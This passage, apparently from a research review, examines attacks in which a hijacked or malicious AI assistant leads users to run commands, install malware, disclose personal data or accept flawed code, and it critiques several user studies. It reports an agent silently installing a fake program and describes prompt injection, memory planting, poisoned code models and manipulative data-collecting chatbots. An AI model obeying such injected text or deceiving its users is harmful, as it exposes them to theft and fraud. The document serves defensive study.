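Security software may miss this because the victim starts the command. Microsoft first saw the technique between March and June 2024. In one campaign in May 2024, attackers sent tens of thousands of emails to organisations in the United States and Canada. Attackers first directed people to Windows Terminal but later switched to the Run box, perhaps because Terminal's warning about pasted text had deterred some victims. By 2025, campaigns were targeting thousands of devices a day.

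ClickFix accounted for 47% of the initial-access cases handled by Defender Experts, a Microsoft service that looks for intruders in customers' systems, according to The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026). News reports often cite this figure. SC Media, summarising Microsoft's Digital Defense Report for 2025, describes it less precisely as the share of attacks that began with ClickFix, ahead of phishing at 35%, but it doesn't cover all cybercrime. Microsoft's incident responders, who investigate breaches, traced 28% of them to phishing or social engineering of any kind. Neither figure shows how often people who see a ClickFix page follow its instructions, because neither counts those who leave.

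Criminals have kept using ClickFix. *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* (Palmer, 2026) reported in June that the security company ReliaQuest had found it had become the leading way to deliver malware, with victims on both Windows and Macs. In August, *TerminalFix campaign deploys a reverse tunnel through multistage intrusion* (Patil, Natarajan and Raghavan, 2026) described another campaign, which used fake human-verification checks to give attackers a hidden connection into the victim's network.

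People already run commands when unfamiliar websites ask them to, often enough that criminals keep using this trick. A hijacked assistant that asked its user to run a command would be making the same request.

### Malware instructions in shared ChatGPT and Grok conversations

Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* describes a password stealer that the security company investigated on a customer's Mac on December 5, 2025. The infection began with the user's Google search for how to clear disk space, not with the phishing email or ClickFix page Huntress had expected. Two of the top results were conversations with ChatGPT and with Grok, xAI's assistant, both on the companies' real websites. Each contained polite, numbered instructions for cleaning up a Mac, including a command to paste into Terminal.

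The user opened the ChatGPT conversation and ran the command. The command downloaded a script that prompted the user for the Mac's password, checked it and used it to take full control of the computer. The script then installed Atomic Stealer (AMOS), which steals saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware could also replace two popular wallet applications with fake copies that prompted the owner for their recovery phrase.

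The attacker had created the conversation, used the sharing feature to make it public and pushed it up the search results. Huntress got similar results for several other searches about storage on Macs, but it describes only the one victim and reports no response from OpenAI or xAI.

The victim read a page that a stranger had written and ChatGPT merely hosted, so the victim's own assistant was not hijacked. If the victim had opened ChatGPT and asked the same question, the attacker's conversation would not have affected the answer unless ChatGPT had found and read it. Criminals can therefore exploit an assistant's name and familiar format without compromising anyone's assistant.

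Even that is hard to separate from other influences. Huntress argues that the victim trusted the search engine, the website and the format, and notes that people also copy commands from Apple's support forums and Reddit. The victim might well have followed the same steps on an ordinary help page.

### Add-ons that have the agent ask its owner

The criminals behind Atomic Stealer later tried using real assistants in their attacks. OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers and extend with add-ons called skills, which are largely written instructions for the agent. In February 2026, Trend Micro reported 39 skills that told the agent it had to install another program before using them. The program was fake, and installing it started the theft.

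When the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, it recognised the trick and stopped. When it ran on GPT-4o, an older model, it either installed the program without telling the user or kept prompting the user to install what it called a driver. Trend Micro doesn't say how many trials it ran, so the results don't measure how much the models differ. Both models are now well behind the latest ones.

The silent installation needed less from the user, but even when the agent obeyed completely, the malware still had to ask the user for the Mac's password, through a fake dialog box, and for permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. If the user complied, the malware copied documents, notes and stored passwords and sent them to the attacker.

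This is the closest criminal case to the attack CloudSEK staged. It fits the definition of a user-mediated attack better than the shared conversations do, because the criminals compromised part of the victim's own agent, which then passed their request to its owner. The skills were real criminal tools, but Trend Micro observed the agent's behaviour in its own tests.

Others found many more malicious skills, although not all of them worked by asking the user. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, reports that Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks, and that Koi Security counted 341 malicious skills. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills target OpenClaw users* reports that one account's skills were downloaded almost 7,000 times. Some of those downloads may have come from researchers or automated programs, and a download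 does not mean that the agent or its owner completed the installation. None of these sources confirms a number of victims.

The operators of ClawHub, the main site for sharing skills, had removed all 39 by the time Trend Micro published, but copies remained in the site's code repository. Trend Micro also found malicious skills on other sites.

### Emails written for the assistant as well as the reader

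In October 2026, the security company Barracuda reported a phishing campaign that resembles the Gemini and Copilot demonstrations. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a message that looked to the human reader like ordinary internal mail and carried a password-protected attachment, with the password in the text. The message also contained hidden instructions that could lead an assistant to describe it as legitimate or urgent when summarizing the inbox.

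Someone who would have skipped the email might go back to it because the assistant has put it at the top of the list. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a priority action about changing a supplier's payment details. An employee who made the change would send the supplier's next payment to the attacker, much like the finance worker in Sotiropoulos's example.

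These emails show that criminals have tried the technique, but not that it worked. Barracuda did not identify any assistant that obeyed the hidden text or any person who acted on the result, and it did not say how large the campaign was. An attacker loses little by including the hidden text, because the email can still fool the reader directly if the assistant ignores it.

In a summary of its latest Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2026) says that the injection of malicious links made up 52% of the attack activity it observed against AI systems on its Azure cloud service between July 2025 and June 2026. It is unclear how many of those links reached a person or how many people clicked them.

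### Companies that plant themselves in an assistant's memory

Ordinary businesses have used the same methods to promote themselves. Some websites offer a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some of these requests also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations. Its researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were in fields including finance, health and law, and one was a security vendor.

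All of them were real businesses, and some makers of tools for building such buttons advertise the buttons as a way to get into an assistant's memory. The buttons are meant for marketing, but they work much like Greshake and colleagues' memory test.

This attack relies on two actions by the user. The first is the click, which delivers the instruction as if the user had typed it. This gets around any defence that trusts the user's messages, as FIDES does by default. The second, which may come weeks later, is asking for advice and following a biased recommendation. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions with a cloud provider that the assistant has learned to favour.

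Microsoft's findings don't include a real buyer of this kind. The researchers counted attempts to change what assistants remember, and note that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Harm would also be hard to document, because a customer who chose a slightly worse product might never find out. Microsoft says that it has added protections to Copilot, that several behaviours from earlier reports no longer work, and that users can view and delete what Copilot remembers.

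The table compares the cases. "None known" under victims means that there is no documented victim, though people may still have been harmed.

| Case | Setting | What the attacker controlled | What the user had to do | Documented victims | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini email summaries, 2025 | Demonstration | Text in an email | Call a phone number | None known | Google updated its models and blocked phishing links |
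| CloudSEK's test, 2025 | Demonstration | Text in a web page | Run a command | None known | None known |
| Copilot email summaries, 2026 | Demonstration | Text in an email | Click a link | None known | Microsoft finished its fixes in March 2026 |
| Radware's tests, 2026 | Demonstration | Text in a document or email | Open a file, and in one version enter passwords and card details | None known | OpenAI rejected the report; the attack later stopped working on both assistants |
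| ChatGPhish, 2026 | Demonstration | Text in a web page | Click a link or scan a QR code | None known | No sign of a fix by May 31, 2026; current state unclear |
| Invitation Trap, 2026 | Demonstration with simulated users | The model's instructions | Accept a suggestion | None known | None known |
| ClickFix, since 2024 | Criminal | A web page, usually with no AI | Run a command | Many | Microsoft detects it and advises customers |
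| Shared ChatGPT and Grok chats, 2025 | Criminal | A public conversation, not the victim's assistant | Run a command and enter a password | One described in detail | None known |
| OpenClaw skills, 2026 | Criminal | An add-on to the user's agent | Install a program, enter a password | None confirmed, despite thousands of downloads | ClawHub removed the 39 skills |
| Emails aimed at assistants, 2026 | Criminal | Text in an email | Open an attachment or change payment details | None known | None known |
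| Memory planting, 2026 | Commercial | A request behind a button | Click, then follow later advice | None known | Microsoft added protections to Copilot |

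## How often do users notice that their assistant is deceiving them?

Few victims have been documented, so the evidence on how often people notice comes from experiments. In the most direct one, Li and colleagues had people work with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. The 8.6% noticing rate mentioned earlier is probably the share of tasks, not of people, and nobody in the study used an honest agent for comparison. Later experiments have also found low rates. Some also recorded what people did next, and noticing a problem often had little to do with whether they avoided the harm.

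### How the HAT-Lab experiment worked

Li and colleagues built a platform called HAT-Lab and recruited paid participants through the research website Prolific. They excluded 26 people for rushing, ignoring instructions or giving poor answers, which left 303. About half of them used AI every day, nearly nine in ten had a university degree, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs.

Participants first answered questions about how much they trusted AI, then completed three tasks, each with a different agent and realistic material such as an inbox, a set of résumés or a program's source code. A tutorial encouraged them to concentrate on the work, and the researchers explained the deception only after the study. The session took about 40 minutes.

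The study used nine tasks in three sets of three, and every task contained an attack. Five attacks corrupted what the agent perceived by hiding instructions in material it read. Three corrupted its memory, and one corrupted its actions through the description of a tool. The agents ran on GPT-4o. In tests before the study, the attacks worked 98.9% of the time, so nearly all participants would have encountered the intended deception.

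| Task | What the researchers corrupted | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Perception: hidden text in a job advertisement | Spelled "University" as "Universität" |
| Choose a job candidate | Perception: an invisible layer in a résumé | Overrated one candidate |
| Write a medical report | Perception: hidden text in a patient's questionnaire | Reported a falsely high risk |
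| Assess a candidate's code | Perception: a comment in the code | Gave a flawed assessment |
| Answer a question from the web | Perception: a page in the search results | Stopped searching and invented citations |
| Add a package to a program | Memory: a false guide among the agent's documents | Recommended a malicious package |
| Book a medical appointment, then a flight | Memory: details left over from the first booking | Put health information in the flight booking |
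| Answer email | Memory: instructions in a message | Sent personal data to the attacker and deleted the evidence |
| Choose a ride | Action: the description of a booking tool | Added $10 to a competitor's fare |

Each participant also received one of three warnings, chosen at random, and there was no control group without a warning. Some saw a single notice before they started. Others saw an icon and a short reminder with every answer. The rest saw a dialog when the agent produced something suspicious and had to acknowledge it before continuing.

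Li and colleagues measured noticing with one question about each task. For the cover letters, they asked, "Did you notice anything unusual or questionable in the CoverLetterAgent's generated cover letters?" Participants could answer yes, no or unsure. Those who answered yes or unsure counted as having noticed, and they then described what had seemed odd. The researchers counted a description as a correct identification if it matched the way the attack worked.

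### A coding task and a medical task

In the package task, the participant wanted to add a function to a real open-source program. Programmers usually do this by installing a package, which is ready-made code published by someone else. The agent could search a collection of developer documents, where the researchers had planted a false guide. It found and followed the guide, recommending a malicious package with a name very close to that of a legitimate one. A participant could have caught this by checking the name against an official source, but the advice otherwise looked like a normal answer.

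This task most resembles a user-mediated attack because the agent proposes the harmful step and the developer would carry it out. Among participants who saw only the one-time notice, none of the technical professionals and 8.1% of the others noticed anything unusual.

In the medical task, the agent wrote a report from a patient's answers to the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question depression questionnaire. Hidden text in the file made the agent miscalculate the score and report a dangerously high risk for someone who was not severely depressed. The true score is the sum of the nine answers, so a participant could have found the error with a minute of arithmetic, but only 7.3% of participants noticed.

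Participants rated this as the most serious of the nine attacks, at 4.33 out of 5. Li and colleagues conclude that people know when a task is risky but don't act any more safely. But in their sample questionnaire, the question about severity comes after the one about noticing, and it begins by telling participants that someone had manipulated the output. If the medical questionnaire followed the same pattern, the ratings show how serious people considered the attack once they had heard about it, not whether they were worried while working.

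### How many noticed

Users noticed the deception in 8.6% of cases with the one-time notice, 20.0% with the persistent reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting alert. They correctly identified it less often, in 2.7% of cases with the notice and 17.2% with the alert.

Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but the numbers in their tables fit a share of tasks instead. The notice group had 183 people, and no whole number out of 183 comes to 8.6%. Those people completed 549 tasks, and 47 out of 549 is 8.6%. The other two rates fit 36 and 45 out of 180 tasks each. Together that makes 128 out of 909 tasks, or 14.1%, which is the overall rate the researchers report.

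The share of people who noticed at least one attack is higher than the share of attacks noticed. Elsewhere in the paper, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) count as having noticed an attack. The 47 reports in the notice group must have come from between 16 and 47 people, or 9% to 26% of the group. On these figures, an attacker who tries once would go unnoticed about eleven times out of twelve, but one who keeps targeting the same user is more likely to be noticed.

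The two stronger warnings, the reminder and the alert, both did better than the notice, and the difference between them is small enough to be chance. The alert appeared when the output was suspicious, which showed people where to look, but a real product might not be able to do this. People in the alert group correctly explained about two-thirds of the problems they noticed, compared with about a third in the notice group, though some may have learned the explanation from the alert itself. Even with the alert, participants reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of the tasks.

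How much the alert helped depended on the task. With the alert, 40% of users noticed the deception in the cover letters, rather than 6.3%, and 50% noticed it in the web search, rather than 9.8%. The increases were smaller for the ride, from 7.9% to 15%, and the email, from 9.3% to 15%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. Users can see a strange spelling on the page, but they have to look up the real fare to confirm that the one they were given is false. This explanation is plausible, although each alert figure probably comes from about 20 people, so 15% would be three of them. A malicious link or command is probably more like the false fare, since the user has to look elsewhere to find out that it is harmful.

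### Expertise and confidence

Technical professionals noticed the deception less often than other participants under all three warnings: 6.8% against 9.6% with the notice, 18.4% against 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% against 26.5% with the alert. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge the quality of an agent's output and assume the agent produced it honestly.

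The evidence that expertise makes people worse at noticing attacks is weak. The published percentages correspond to 44 noticed attacks in 357 tasks (12.3%) for the 119 technical professionals and 84 in 552 (15.2%) for the 184 other participants. If there were no real difference between the groups, a gap this large would still appear about one time in five. The gap in the package task looks more dramatic, but Li and colleagues do not give the group sizes for it. Their percentages for the two coding tasks would fit 22 professionals and 37 others, in which case no professionals and three others noticed the package attack. It is safer to conclude that technical expertise gave no visible protection. The study also provides little evidence about other kinds of experts, because a programmer has no special knowledge of hiring or depression.

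More confident participants were no better at noticing attacks. Before the tasks, 75.3% of participants felt sure that they could spot problems in AI output. The more confident ones noticed 8.0% of the attacks and the less confident ones 8.9%, a difference that is almost certainly due to chance. Participants who said they often double-checked AI output did no better than those who said they rarely did.

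Participants who had heard of or experienced problems with AI, or weren't sure whether they had, noticed 9.5% of attacks, compared with 5.0% for everyone else, so this background may have helped a little. The findings on initial trust are inconsistent. Participants who noticed an attack had started with slightly less trust in AI than the rest (3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale), but when Li and colleagues divided participants into low-trust and high-trust groups, both groups noticed attacks at almost exactly the same rate.

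Some statistics also differ between the text and the tables. For the comparison of initial trust, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real one) is 0.021 in the text and 0.007 in the table. For double-checking, it is 0.045 in the text and 0.054 in the table, so only the value in the text is below the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

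Noticing was most strongly linked to what participants thought during the task. Those who found the output inconsistent with their expectations noticed 24.3% of attacks, against 6.9% for the others, and the gap was similar between people who trusted the output less and those who trusted it more. Li and colleagues treat these judgments as predictors of noticing, but participants gave them after seeing the output, on the same questionnaire. Someone who has just spotted "Universität" in a cover letter will naturally rate the letter as less consistent and trust it less, so the noticing may have come first.

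### Six ways to miss an attack

Li and colleagues used participants' comments to identify six patterns of thinking that they believe make people vulnerable. One is being absorbed in the task. An IT professional who saw no risk alerts said they had been "more focused on solving problems", and only 24% of people in the notice group said they had seen the notice. Another is checking only part of the work. One student looked at the first few results and, when those were right, trusted the rest. A hijacked assistant can exploit this habit by doing most of the task correctly.

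Other participants had doubts about security but set them aside because they found the agents so useful. Some, particularly technical users, assumed that an agent that performed well must also be safe. Good experiences also made people less careful. A teacher who used to think that AI needed checking two or three times decided after the session that "this was just fine".

Warnings can also reassure people. Participants who saw reminders or alerts but missed the attacks often said they trusted AI more afterwards. One said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". They seem to have taken the warnings as proof that the AI had built-in safeguards. This could be dangerous if people also conclude that an answer without a warning has passed a check.

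Part of the increase in trust may be unrelated to warnings, since people who missed the attack would believe they had just completed three tasks successfully with an AI agent. Without a comparison group that saw no warning, the two effects are hard to separate. The claim that people welcome interruptions has a similar problem. Li and colleagues cite the alert group's high pleasantness ratings, but these came mainly from people who noticed no attack, whose average was 4.59 out of 5, compared with 3.96 for those who noticed one.

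The six patterns are believable, but Li and colleagues support them with quotations and don't say how many participants fitted each one. They also argue that the patterns build on one another, so that usefulness leads to less checking and eventually to complete reliance. Comments from different people after a single session can't show such a sequence.

### What the noticing rate leaves out

The most serious gap is the lack of an honest agent for comparison. Some people will find something odd in almost any AI output, and "unsure" was enough to count. If 5% of participants would have said the same about an agent that nobody had tampered with, more than half of the 8.6% would have nothing to do with the attack. The 2.7% who could explain the attack had certainly noticed something real, so the rate of genuine noticing with a one-time notice is probably between 2.7% and 8.6%.

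The timing of the questionnaires could also have raised the rates. The question about severity revealed the attack, so any participants who answered it after their first task would have been watching for attacks in the next two. Li and colleagues say in one place that the questions about anomalies came after all the tasks, and in another that they measured noticing during the tasks.

The paper is also unclear about who was in which group. According to the description of the method, random assignment put 101 people in the notice group, 103 in the reminder group and 99 in the alert group. In the results, those groups have 183, 60 and 60 people. Both sets of numbers total 303, and neither the main text nor the appendices explain the change. If the researchers moved people after the random assignment, perhaps according to which warning they remembered, the groups might have differed in more than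 their warnings.

Most of the tasks did not require the user to do anything dangerous. The email agent stole the data by itself, and the booking agent disclosed the health information. Three tasks depended more on whether the user installed the package, hired the wrong candidate or paid for the wrong ride, but Li and colleagues do not report how many people accepted the advice.

### Other experiments

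Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, ran a smaller study that did record what people accepted. They asked 21 participants, mostly graduate students with security training, to complete two programming tasks with ChatGPT. For eight of them, the researchers had altered ChatGPT's Custom Instructions, a setting whose text goes to the model with every request. The other 13 used a browser with a malicious extension that replaced ChatGPT's code with code from another model. Both attacks were meant to plant a security flaw in the answer to each task.

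Seven of the eight people in the first group submitted code with both flaws, and ten of the 13 in the second group missed both. Only two of the 21 reported anything odd, and neither realised there had been an attack. One said that the ChatGPT page did not have a secure connection, then submitted the flawed code. The other thought that text from a previous participant was still on the clipboard, and submitted clean code.

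As in HAT-Lab, confidence and programming expertise were not clearly related to how participants did. Those who said they had considered that ChatGPT's answers might be malicious missed fewer flaws, but Ryu and colleagues tested several such factors on only 21 people, so this could easily be a coincidence. Some participants may also have ended up with clean code by luck, because the extension let ChatGPT's own code through when an answer contained several pieces of code.

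No one in the EviLLM study used an untampered ChatGPT for comparison, and programmers often miss security flaws without any attacker involved. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), none of 44 professional developers produced a fully secure program, with or without GitHub Copilot, even though they knew that the researchers would evaluate security. Many did not realise that their finished code was insecure. The EviLLM participants may therefore have missed the flaws because such flaws are hard to see, rather than because they trusted ChatGPT too much, though the attacker benefits equally in both cases.

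*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) includes the comparison that these two studies lack. Its 36 participants worked with a coding agent that sometimes gave correct results, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced a defect with no outward sign. There was no attacker. Participants were often highly confident while missing the silent defects. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. Telling users to check an assistant's work may therefore achieve little unless they know what to check for.

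In the largest experiment, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book, most of them with help from a chatbot running on one of five leading models. A randomly selected fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. The chatbot's operator, rather than an outside hijacker, was misusing it, but the users were in a similar position because they thought the chatbot was helping them find a book they would like, while it had instructions to sell them particular titles.

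When the chatbot had instructions to persuade people, 22.3% of them reported noticing any bias. When it also had instructions to hide what it was doing, 14.6% did. Salvi and colleagues gave another group a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Their figures imply that about one in ten people in that group also reported bias, and most of the books those people named were not sponsored. That one in ten is a rough estimate of how many people will report a problem when there is very little to notice, and it is close to HAT-Lab's 8.6%, though the questions and tasks were different.

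In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a script of ten manipulative messages, such as flattery, biased praise for a hotel or a false claim to have personal memories. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative during the chat, but 120 of them flagged none of the scripted messages.

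| Study | Who misused the assistant | Participants | How many noticed something | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Simulated attacker | 303 | 8.6%, 20.0% or 25.0% of attacks, depending on the warning | None with an honest agent |
| Ryu and colleagues | Simulated attacker | 21 | 2 people | None with an honest assistant |
| Salvi and colleagues | Simulated operator with products to sell | 2,012 | 22.3% of people, or 14.6% when the chatbot hid its aim | Yes, with neutral descriptions |
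| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Nobody; the manipulation was scripted | 150 | 20% of people flagged at least one of ten messages | None without manipulation |

### Noticing and compliance

A low noticing rate does not tell us how many people would be harmed. For a user-mediated attack, the chance that the user carries out the harmful act is:

P(act) = P(notice) × P(act | notice) + P(not notice) × P(act | not notice)

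HAT-Lab measured only P(notice). A user who saw nothing wrong with the recommended package might still not have installed it, perhaps because they already had one that did the job, and a user who had doubts might have installed it anyway. The 8.6% figure is therefore compatible with almost any compliance rate, and it doesn't show that the attack would have succeeded in the other 91.4% of cases.

The book experiment shows that noticing persuasion and resisting it are only loosely connected. When the chatbot promoted sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 26.8% when it described all books neutrally. Salvi and colleagues warned another group that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled each of those "Sponsored". This roughly doubled how accurately people identified the promoted books afterwards, from 17.9% to 35.1%. But 55.5% chose one anyway, and the drop from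 61.2% was small enough to be chance. Perhaps they didn't mind the promotion, since a sponsored book can still be good.

When the chatbot concealed its aim, fewer people noticed the persuasion, but the share who chose a sponsored book also fell, to 40.7%. The models were subtler partly because they praised the sponsored books less and criticised the others less. An attacker who wants a hijacked assistant to stay unnoticed may face the same trade-off, although a request that fits the task, like the package recommendation, might need little persuasion.

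Poonsiriwong and colleagues found the reverse, with people complying less without noticing much more manipulation. They gave some participants a cartoon dog. When a separate model detected manipulation, the dog barked and showed a short question about the message, which the user could dismiss. People without help followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions, while those with the dog followed 53.7%. In one choice, the chatbot favoured a hotel that was more expensive and had lower ratings than its neighbour. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those with the dog. But the two groups flagged about the same small share of manipulative messages, 3.7% and 4.3%, and gave similar answers when asked later how much manipulation there had been.

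Some people may have noticed the manipulation and not bothered to click the flag, though this would not explain the similar answers afterwards. The dog may also have simply made people more hesitant. It barked about four times per person at messages with no scripted manipulation, and repeated warnings may lead users to turn down suggestions in general. When users had to type a reply to the dog before continuing, they followed 63.0% of the suggestions, which was not clearly different from the rate with no dog or with one they could dismiss.

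In HAT-Lab, an alert like this would have counted as a failure because it did not make people more likely to say that something was wrong, even though it worked for the person choosing the hotel. By the same measure, the programmer who noticed the insecure connection in Ryu and colleagues' study would have counted as a success, but still submitted the attacker's code.

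## How readily do people follow an assistant's instructions or give it private information?

Other researchers have measured people's behavior, mainly how often they tell a chatbot personal details and how often they act on its bad advice. People did both often, though the rates differed widely between tasks.

### A trial of chatbots that ask personal questions

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to talk to one of twelve chatbots. The researchers made the twelve by combining three language models with four sets of standing instructions. One set produced an ordinary chatbot, and the other three told the model to collect personal information during the conversation:

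- The direct chatbot openly asked for personal details at every turn.
- The user-benefit chatbot first answered the user's request and then asked.
- The reciprocal chatbot also answered and asked, but it sympathised with the user, told short stories about people in similar situations and promised confidentiality.

The participants came from Prolific, had used chatbots before and could talk about whatever they liked. They knew only that the study was about their experience with a chatbot. The researchers explained the real purpose afterwards and let people withdraw their data.

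These chatbots were malicious from the start rather than hijacked later. But their instructions resembled those that Greshake and colleagues had injected into Bing Chat to learn a journalist's name, so the conversations were probably similar to those a hijacked assistant would produce.

To measure disclosure, the researchers had another model search each conversation for 103 kinds of personal information and counted the items it found. One researcher also coded 60 conversations by hand, and the results agreed well with the model's (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

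### What people disclosed

The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most information, in similar amounts. The reciprocal chatbot collected less, and the ordinary chatbot collected almost nothing. Zhan and colleagues plot these amounts without giving averages, but every difference except the one between the direct and user-benefit chatbots was far too large to be due to chance.

In one study, more than 90% of the people who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed personal information. Only 24% of people disclosed any on a web form that asked for personal details before the chat in exchange for a more personalised experience. More than 80% of the chatbot users responded to every personal question, compared with 6% of those who saw the form.

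The gap between the malicious chatbots and the ordinary one is less surprising because the ordinary chatbot rarely asked personal questions. The trial mostly shows that people tend to answer such questions when they come up in a conversation. The user-benefit strategy may have made no difference because the direct chatbot often behaved the same way. In 54.1% of its conversations, the direct chatbot helped the user before asking for anything, without being told to.

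In the trial, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 collected significantly more information than the 8-billion-parameter version. It wrote more natural replies but tended to ask several questions at once. People were more likely to say that it asked for too much, but they did not see it as a greater privacy risk. A small model from Mistral collected the least, partly because it often stopped asking after the first few exchanges. All three models are now old and weak, so the trial may understate what a current model could collect.

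### Why the sympathetic chatbot got truer answers

Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal strategy the clear winner because people saw it as less risky than the other two malicious strategies and were less likely to lie to it, even though it collected less information. Participants trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot and reported giving false information to the two at similarly low rates.

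The researchers checked some of these reports by comparing what people had told the chatbots with Prolific's records of their age, gender, country and other details. They drew a random sample of 70 people who said they had given false information and 70 who said they had been truthful. Only 61 of the 140 had disclosed something that showed whether they had lied, and 57 of those had reported their behaviour accurately. Of the 40 people who had verifiably lied, 16 had talked to the direct chatbot, 17 to the user-benefit chatbot, four to the reciprocal chatbot and three to the ordinary one. The last number is low partly because people gave the ordinary chatbot few checkable details.

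Judging by participants' comments, the reciprocal chatbot may have met less resistance because its questions usually followed from what the user had just said. By contrast, one person who wanted advice on changing jobs complained that the user-benefit chatbot asked for their name and age when they had expected questions about their skills. People expressed discomfort in 33.6% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the user-benefit chatbot. Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, though a few people found its stories inauthentic, and one told it, "You're just an AI".

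The trial can't show which part of the reciprocal chatbot's strategy mattered, because the chatbot's instructions combined sympathy, stories, reassurance and a promise of confidentiality. The promise alone might have made people feel safer. It is also unclear which chatbot would be most useful to an attacker. Zhan and colleagues did not subtract false answers from the totals, so the direct chatbot may still have collected more true information than the reciprocal one. The reciprocal chatbot's advantage would matter most to an attacker who needs one correct answer, such as a pseudonymous writer's real name, or who wants the user to come back.

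The 90% figure is very weak evidence of how many people would type a password or a login code into a chat. The people in this trial mostly disclosed their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. These are normal things to mention in conversation, while most people have heard many times that they should never share a password. The software also looked for card numbers and national identity numbers, but more sensitive information came up less often, and the researchers could not tell whether people had held it back or the chatbots had seldom asked for it.

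### Programmers with a poisoned assistant

The first experiments on whether people act on an assistant's output studied programmers. For *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited 30 professional developers from three companies, including 12 security specialists. Ten used a tool that wrote code from an English description, much as ChatGPT does. Another ten used a completion tool, which suggests the next piece of code as the programmer types. The other ten had no AI tool.

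Everyone wrote three short programs: one to encrypt a text, one to query a database and one to look up an internet address. The researchers had trained the model behind both tools to suggest insecure code when a request contained particular words that the tasks naturally called for. In the encryption task, for example, it suggested writing the key into the program, where anyone with the code could read it.

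| Security flaw | Accepted the attacker's code from the chat-style tool | Accepted it from the completion tool | Made the same kind of mistake with no AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key written into the program | 90% | 40% | 44% |
| Weak method of encryption | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| Database open to injected commands | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Operating system open to injected commands | 70% | 30% | 20% |

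The last column matters because an attacker gains little from planting a mistake that people would make anyway. Nine of the ten developers without an AI tool left the database open to attack, so the poisoned tool could hardly have made things worse. Its effect was much clearer on the encryption task, where only one of the nine developers who finished without a tool got the method wrong.

The completion tool's lower rates don't show that its users were more careful. Many of them started by pasting in blocks of code from the web, which didn't trigger the tool's suggestions. Others typed out code they had found online and ignored the suggestions. One security specialist chose a safe encryption method, ran into an unrelated error and then accepted the tool's insecure method while trying to fix it. People may be more willing to take a suggestion when they are stuck, which is also when they are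 likely to ask an assistant for help.

Four users of the chat-style tool admitted they weren't confident they understood the code. They pasted it in and checked whether it did what the task required. Checking this way involves running the code, so if the attacker had planted malware rather than just a security flaw, the check could have triggered it. But malware might have looked stranger than a weak encryption setting, and the developers might have rejected it.

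This experiment is out of date as a guide to the tools, because it used a model with about 6 billion parameters that nobody would choose today. An online study by Perry and colleagues from the same period had no attacker. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in that study who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

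More recent results are similar. Most participants in Ryu and colleagues' experiment let the attacker's flaws through. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, an assistant that had not been hijacked helped professional developers write working programs, but only a few thought about security while using it. An attacker who plants insecure code therefore faces little checking.

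Users of coding agents now also have to decide whether to let the agent run commands and read files. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The survey relied on self-reports and did not test whether anyone would approve a malicious command.

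### Security settings changed on bad advice

*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing a hijacked assistant with ordinary users. The researchers asked 15 people who were not security professionals to set up a work laptop with help from a company chatbot. The five tasks covered passwords, the firewall, antivirus software, disk encryption and the screen lock. The chatbot gave mostly sound advice for the first three tasks. The researchers then secretly replaced it with a version trained to give harmful advice, such as using a password of three or four characters or turning off the screen lock.

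Participants followed the bad advice in 16 of the 30 harmful tasks (53%). Lit and colleagues also write that eight people followed all of it and four followed some of it. Each person had two harmful tasks, so that would come to 20. They don't explain the difference. On either count, people followed the advice more than half the time. Nobody realised that the chatbot had been compromised.

People rated the harmful chatbot as untrustworthy in 17 tasks and trustworthy in 11, but some who distrusted it followed its advice anyway, including two who didn't know what else to do. One complained that the chatbot gave no good reason for its password advice, then made a password from the names of a person and a pet. The other had no experience with firewalls and followed the firewall instructions despite having "little confidence" in them.

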